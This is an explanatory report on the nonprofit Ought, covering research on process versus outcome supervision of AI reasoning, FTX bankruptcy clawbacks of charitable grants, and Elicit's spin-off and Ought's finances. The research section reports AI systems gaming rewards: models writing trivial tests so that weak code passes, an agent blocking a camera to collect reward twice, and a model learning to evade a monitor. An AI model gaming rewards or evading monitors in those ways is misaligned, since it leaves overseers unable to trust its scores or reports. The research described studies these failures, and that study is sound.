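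Their experiment supports what that conclusion says about performance much better than what it says about safety. The reward model only chose among solutions from a fixed model. Nobody trained the fixed model to get high scores, so it had no chance to learn to write steps that merely looked right, which is the danger Ought has to address in its argument. The people who labeled the steps could also see the correct final answers.

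### Reasoning models trained on answers

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that a model could learn long chains of reasoning with no grades on the reasoning. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem, and a program gave each attempt one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. Training then reinforced attempts that scored above the group's average and discouraged those below it.

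During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It reached 86.7 percent when the most common answer from several attempts was used. The model also began to check its work and try alternative approaches without being shown how. This gave some support to DeepSeek's earlier suspicion that human patterns of reasoning might hold a model back.

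DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks, whether they judged answers or steps, because models trained at scale learned to exploit the reward models' mistakes, and retraining the reward models to keep up would have been expensive. DeepSeek had tried step-level rewards early on. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), it gave up because it was hard to define a small step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, and because a model that scored steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking".

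These reasons affect Ought's two arguments differently. Ought had predicted that AI would advance fastest where outcomes are easy to measure, as they are in mathematics and programming. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success without step rewards largely to checkable answers, and adds that rewards for outcomes alone may not suffice for subjective tasks such as creative writing. So there is still a case for process supervision on tasks without an answer key. The difficulty of defining and judging steps is more damaging, because it is likely to be greatest on those same tasks. However, DeepSeek's failure does not directly test Ought's design, because DeepSeek tried to grade steps within one model's continuous reasoning, while Ought wanted separate model calls with clearly defined jobs.

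Training on answers also made R1-Zero's reasoning hard to follow, and it sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished R1 model, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of more readable reasoning and a reward for staying in one language. The reward slightly reduced performance, which DeepSeek accepted to make the reasoning easier to read. Ought had expected this kind of tradeoff, in which each gain in clarity lowers performance on the final measure.

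A model's reasoning can be readable without being supervised. Like Ought, Uesato and colleagues had cautioned that a model's written steps need not represent its internal computation. Ought's remedy of isolating each step does not apply to R1, which writes its reasoning and answer in one continuous response.

### Rewarding foresight

A system can still game its final score when an overseer grades every step. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, demonstrated this and proposed a remedy. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each step to maximize its own reward plus the expected rewards of all later steps, so it can reinforce an early step for making later grades easier to win.

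MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later. The system can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's judgment, and training does not reward it for later benefits the overseer cannot foresee. Uesato and colleagues had used a version of this idea in 2022, when they trained on step scores and treated each reasoning step as a separate episode.

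In one experiment, researchers rewarded a Gemini model for writing valid, correct tests for a programming problem and then for writing code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, so poor code scored well. With MONA and the same rewards, it scored lower on its own tests but better on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

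In a small simulated world that allowed longer plans, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the task. Agents that optimized far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the MONA agent had to look somewhat further ahead to do the task well, but they could still find a setting at which it did so without cheating. In another test, with language models, ordinary training also taught a model to evade a monitor, while MONA did not.

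The remedy works only if approval reflects whether a step seems good in advance. When the researchers replaced an overseer's opinion with the actual result of letting a fixed model finish the task, the cheating returned. This finding closely matches Ought's example of an adviser who learns which decisions look good in foresight, and it gives Ought's preference for process an experimental basis that the mathematics papers did not provide.

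MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that lists the expected answers to the tests, and a system can still gain by misleading its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough to evaluate accurately, so the old problem of dividing up work remains. They also expect MONA to reduce performance. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a famous move that experts at first took for a blunder, and an overseer relying on foresight would probably have discouraged it. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, but thought much stronger ones might need it.

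### Who judges the steps

Human step labels are expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how an earlier system, Math-Shepherd, scored a step by having a model continue from it many times and checking how often the continuations reached the right answer. This costs less than human labeling, but it judges steps by their outcomes. MONA's rule excludes such labels because they bring back the incentive that process supervision was meant to remove.

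Other work gets its step labels from stronger models. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), a benchmark that scores reasoning as well as answers, used Gemini 3 Pro to mark each step as valid or not, showing it the correct final answer, and then trained a smaller model on those labels. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that judges trained on step labels typically failed to generalize to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models simply prompted to critique each step.

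In 2026, some researchers replaced the judge with a mechanical check. *LeanPRM* takes its step labels from Lean, a language for computer-verifiable proofs, and uses them to train a model that assesses proofs in ordinary prose. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses no learned judge, on the grounds that such judges are opaque and easy to game. It builds programs from basic operations and automatically checks that each one meets its declared specification. Both keep Ought's idea of supervising steps while relying less on human graders. They work best where someone can formally define a correct step. Elicit's users face questions such as whether a trial's dropout rate undermines its result, which generally have no such definition and still require judgment.

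## After FTX's collapse: the money, the spin-off and Elicit since

FTX filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on November 11, 2022. The Future Fund's staff announced their resignation the same day, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). Some researchers never received money the fund had promised them, while others tried to repay grants before a court could order them to. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers to cover losses at his hedge fund, Alameda Research, and he later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. Ought had almost certainly received its $5 million by then, so the main question was whether it could keep the money.

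### When an estate can recover a gift

US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate recover some of the payments the company made before it failed and share the money among its creditors. Grantees worried at first about the rule on preferences, which stops a failing company from paying favored creditors ahead of the rest. It covers payments to creditors in the 90 days before the filing, a period that began in mid-August 2022 for FTX. The rule applies to debts, so it is hard to use against a gift unless the donor had already made a binding promise to pay.

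The law on fraudulent transfers was more dangerous for them. It can apply to transfers made in the two years before a bankruptcy filing, even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The estate can win by proving either that the company meant to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that it was insolvent and received less than reasonably equivalent value for its money. The estate can also use state law, which in Delaware generally reaches back four years.

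A recipient who acted in good faith can keep a payment up to the value of what they gave in return. This protects an accountant who did FTX's books at the market rate, but it does little for a charity, because a charity's work may be valuable to the world but gives the donor nothing that creditors can divide.

If the Future Fund paid Ought around May 2022, it did so about six months before the bankruptcy. That is too early for the preference rule but within the two-year period for fraudulent transfers.

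Grantees had another promising defense. The estate can recover only property that belonged to the bankrupt companies, and many grants came through the FTX Foundation, a nonprofit that did not file for bankruptcy. Goodly Labs, a nonprofit working on AI, made this argument when the estate sued it over $500,000 it received in March 2022 and $185,000 that October.

Chief Judge Karen Owens of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware rejected the argument in February 2026, in her *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*. The estate alleged that Bankman-Fried and his associates controlled the foundation and funded it mainly with money mixed with customers' deposits, and that each gift passed from the bankrupt companies through the foundation to Goodly within a day. Owens held that on those facts the money could count as the companies' property, and the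 foundation as their alter ego, meaning a court may disregard its legal separateness. She also found it plausible that the gifts had furthered the fraud by improving the insiders' reputations, which helped to hide the theft and attract new investment.

Owens dismissed a claim of unjust enrichment because the estate had not alleged that Goodly knew about the fraud or did anything wrong. Goodly could still win on the remaining claims, since a judge at this stage must assume the estate's allegations are true. But the estate could have made much the same case against Ought, whose grant probably came between Goodly's two payments.

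The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue. As *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained to grantees, that deadline passed in November 2024, apparently without any attempt to extend it. A demand letter did not pause the deadline. Recipients outside the United States might still face suits under local law, and one grantee in New Zealand expected to wait six years to be certain. For Ought, a US organization, the risk of a new suit ended in November 2024 unless it had signed a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline during negotiations. Any suit the estate had already filed could continue.

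### What happened to other grantees

The estate's lawyers, led by Sullivan & Cromwell, pursued the largest donations first and concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. *FTX examiner report*, which quotes the findings of a court-appointed examiner, gives a total of about $70 million collected from more than 50 nonprofits without litigation, an average of less than $1.4 million each. Ought's $5 million grant was large enough that the lawyers are unlikely to have overlooked it.

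Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, settled for everything it had received in 2022. Cameron (2023) reported the proposed settlement with its US arm in November 2023, in *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*. According to readers in a forum thread started by Habryka, the US and UK arms together paid $26,786,503, and the estate gave up about $2.7 million that the US arm had received in 2018 and 2019. One commenter thought the 2018 gifts would have been much easier to defend, because they were more than four years old and it was harder to show that Alameda was insolvent then.

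Other recipients gave money back. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports university researchers, announced the outcome of settlement proceedings for returning its FTX funds. A commenter on the announcement praised the decision on ethical and strategic grounds. The University of Toronto told The Logic that it was returning its money in full, while two other Ontario universities would not say what they planned to do.

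The estate sued some of those who did not settle. In May 2024 it sued the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and the related organization Lightcone Infrastructure (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*, 2024). A day later, Lever's *FTX Wants Calif. Org To Return $5M In Donations* (2024) described a claim for roughly $5 million against a Berkeley nonprofit, almost certainly the same case. The estate was therefore willing to go to court over a sum the size of Ought's grant, and it also sued over much smaller ones. On November 8, 2024, days before the deadline, it filed the suit against Goodly and another against Spartz Philanthropies, a charity that also operated as Nonlinear. The Spartz suit sought $571,000 (OffshoreAlert, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Spartz Philanthropies*, 2024).

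### Whether grantees should have kept the money

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems, decided within weeks of the bankruptcy to return its FTX grant. ARC's *Funding from FTX* (2022) explained that the $1.25 million belonged "morally (if not legally)" to FTX's customers or creditors. ARC set the money aside until it could return it responsibly, and in 2024 it paid the estate the grant minus legal and administrative costs. ARC called its case straightforward because it had spent little of the money and other donors would fill the gap. It thought the question was more complex for organizations that had already spent their grants, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started.

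Christiano founded ARC, so at least one of Ought's directors had faced the question directly. That doesn't show what Ought decided, because Ought's circumstances were different.

*FTX, golden geese, and the widow's mite*, by a freelance researcher, made the fullest argument for returning unspent money. She had received $33,000 from FTX's charitable arm and still had about a fifth of it when the deadline for lawsuits passed. She argued that prosperity depends on people trusting that others will not steal from them, and that every theft excused by a good cause weakens this trust. In her view, taking the money away is enough to deter most thieves, because they want it for themselves, but when someone steals to fund charitable projects, those projects should not get the money either. She tried for months to return hers to the estate, got no reply, and planned to give it to a food charity that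 would not have interested FTX's donors.

She did not think people were obliged to return money they had already earned or spent, and she defined both broadly. Money spent included taxes on a grant and, for someone who had moved abroad because of a grant, the cost of moving home. Others in the movement compared a grantee who had done the work to an electricity company, which nobody expects to refund a customer's payments if the customer turns out to be a thief.

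A commenter replied that this defense is weaker for charities than for people. A researcher who works for a year gives up the chance to work for someone else during that time. But a cancer charity that spends a thief's $500,000 on cancer research has lost nothing, because funding such research is its whole purpose. If it has to repay the money, it ends up roughly where it would have been without the gift.

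By that standard, Ought's employees had earned their salaries, but Ought itself had a weak claim to whatever remained of the grant. About $1.9 million was left if Ought's $3.12 million of spending in the year to February 2023 came out of the Future Fund's money first, and all of the grant was left if it came out of Ought's older reserves first.

Grantees also had practical reasons to wait. A grantee that returned money outside the legal process risked having to pay twice, and some doubted at first that recovered money would reach customers rather than lawyers or investors. Later, the estate expected to pay customers more than 100 percent of their claims, which seemed to weaken the case for returning anything. But the estate valued those claims at cryptocurrency prices from the time of the bankruptcy, and the freelance researcher pointed out that bitcoin had since risen about sixfold, so a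 customer who had held bitcoin on the exchange was still far worse off than if FTX had kept it safe.

### Elicit leaves Ought

Ought kept raising money after FTX failed. In July 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, published a recommendation for a $358,000 general support grant to Ought. Its summary of Ought's work mentioned both Elicit and the research arguing for process supervision. If Ought received the full amount in the year to February 2024, the grant made up about a quarter of the $1.36 million in contributions that ProPublica lists for that year.

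In September 2023 Ought sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, and most of its staff moved there. The company is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit business whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. Unlike a nonprofit, it can sell shares to investors, and Ought said it made the sale mainly so that Elicit could raise money this way and grow. Ought also received an equity stake in the company, and its directors thought the stake's value made the sale prudent on financial grounds alone.

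Three directors made the decision: Owain Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had joined the board in May. Ought said that none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company, that nonprofit lawyers advised them, and that they had an independent valuation of the property. This mattered because a US charity may not sell its assets to insiders for less than they are worth, and the people who had run Ought were moving to the buyer. Stuhlmüller stepped down as Ought's chief executive in August, and Evans replaced him.

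Stuhlmüller, who had an interest in the buyer, was also Ought's sole member and had a vote on any sale of substantially all its assets. If Elicit's intellectual property made up substantially all of Ought's assets, the sale needed his vote, however independent the directors were. The intellectual property may not have met that description, since Ought also had millions of dollars in cash. Ought's statement does not mention a member's vote, the sale price or the size of the stake.

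Elicit announced $9 million in seed funding, led by Fifty Years, a venture fund that backs science-heavy startups. The individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist; Tom Preston-Werner, a co-founder of GitHub; and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By then more than 200,000 researchers used Elicit each month, compared with about 1,500 users in April 2022. The company also released a new version that could gather findings across many papers, so a user could ask for a list of all the known effects of creatine, for example.

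The announcement repeated Ought's mission of scaling up good reasoning but did not mention process supervision. It presented Elicit as a way to make research faster and more accessible, as one would expect from a company seeking customers and employees. Ought's directors had a broader aim. They wanted progress in machine learning to help people answer hard questions, and thought it might be important to keep that ability as advanced as the technology allowed.

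Ought itself almost stopped operating. Its directors expected it to do very little for the next few years, and to resume activities only if Elicit did well enough to return profits to its investors. Ought's expenses fell to $43,510 in the year to February 2025.

### Two puzzles in Ought's accounts

Ought's net assets fell sharply in the year of the sale and rose even more sharply the year after. The published totals don't show the reason for either change. The figures below come from ProPublica and, for the later year, from Siviq's chart of Ought's finances.

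| | Year to February 2024 | Year to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets at start | $5,706,738 | $1,956,145 |
| Revenue | $2,159,515 | $8,185,576 |
| Expenses | $2,409,810 | $43,510 |
| Other change in net assets | −$3,500,298 | $0 |
| Net assets at end | $1,956,145 | $10,098,211 |

In the year to February 2024, Ought spent $250,295 more than it took in, but its net assets fell by $3.75 million. The other $3.5 million left Ought without being recorded as an ordinary expense. Most of it was probably cash, because Ought held almost nothing else at the start of the year and had less than $2 million in total assets at the end.

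Ought may have repaid part of its grant to the FTX estate. The timing fits, since the estate was collecting from large grantees that year. An organization might well record such a payment as a reversal of earlier income rather than a current expense. The amount is within $300 of $3.5 million, which looks more like a negotiated sum than the result of many small transactions. But it is only 70 percent of the grant, while Effective Ventures repaid all its 2022 money and ARC repaid everything except its costs. FTX does not appear in Ought's statement on the sale or in the published figures.

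The money may instead have gone into the new company. Ought might have given Elicit cash as part of the separation, or bought shares with cash and then valued them at much less than it paid. But Ought described a sale of intellectual property, not a cash investment, and Elicit did not name Ought among the investors in its seed round.

A correction to earlier accounts could also have reduced net assets, for instance if Ought decided it had recorded a gift as income too soon. But a correction on paper would have left Ought with either the cash or a matching debt, and it had neither. Its liabilities in February 2024 were only $3,210.

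Repayment seems the most likely of these explanations, but the evidence is circumstantial. Ought's own explanation should be in Part XI and Schedule O of its full tax return. Part XI lists changes in net assets from sources other than the year's revenue and expenses, and Schedule O is where nonprofits explain such changes in words. The published summaries include neither. Ought has told the tax authorities that it gives its financial statements to anyone who asks.

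The accounts make it unlikely that Ought had repaid the full $5 million by February 2025. Its expenses in the year after the sale were far too small to include a large repayment, and its net assets that year changed by exactly the difference between revenue and expenses. Any large repayment must therefore have come earlier, most likely in the year to February 2024. Even if the unexplained $3.5 million and all of that year's expenses other than pay had gone to the estate, the total would have been about $4.9 million. Ought's total liabilities in February 2025 were $9,476, so it had not recorded a large debt to the estate either.

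The second puzzle is the $8.2 million in revenue that Ought reported for the year to February 2025, when it was barely operating. Siviq's chart shows the total but not the source. A large donation is possible, although an organization with annual expenses of $43,510 had little obvious need for one. Ought's stake in Elicit is a more plausible explanation. Nonprofits normally leave unrealized investment gains out of revenue on this return, so a higher valuation of Elicit would not explain the figure by itself. Ought might have sold some of its shares, perhaps to investors in Elicit's 2025 funding round, if the sale closed before the end of February. It might also have been late in recording the payment it received for its intellectual property. ProPublica lists no revenue from asset sales for the year to February 2024, even though Ought sold its main product that year.

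Ought ended February 2025 with $10.1 million in net assets, about twice the Future Fund's grant. If most of that is Elicit stock, Ought cannot easily spend it until someone buys the shares or Elicit pays out profits.
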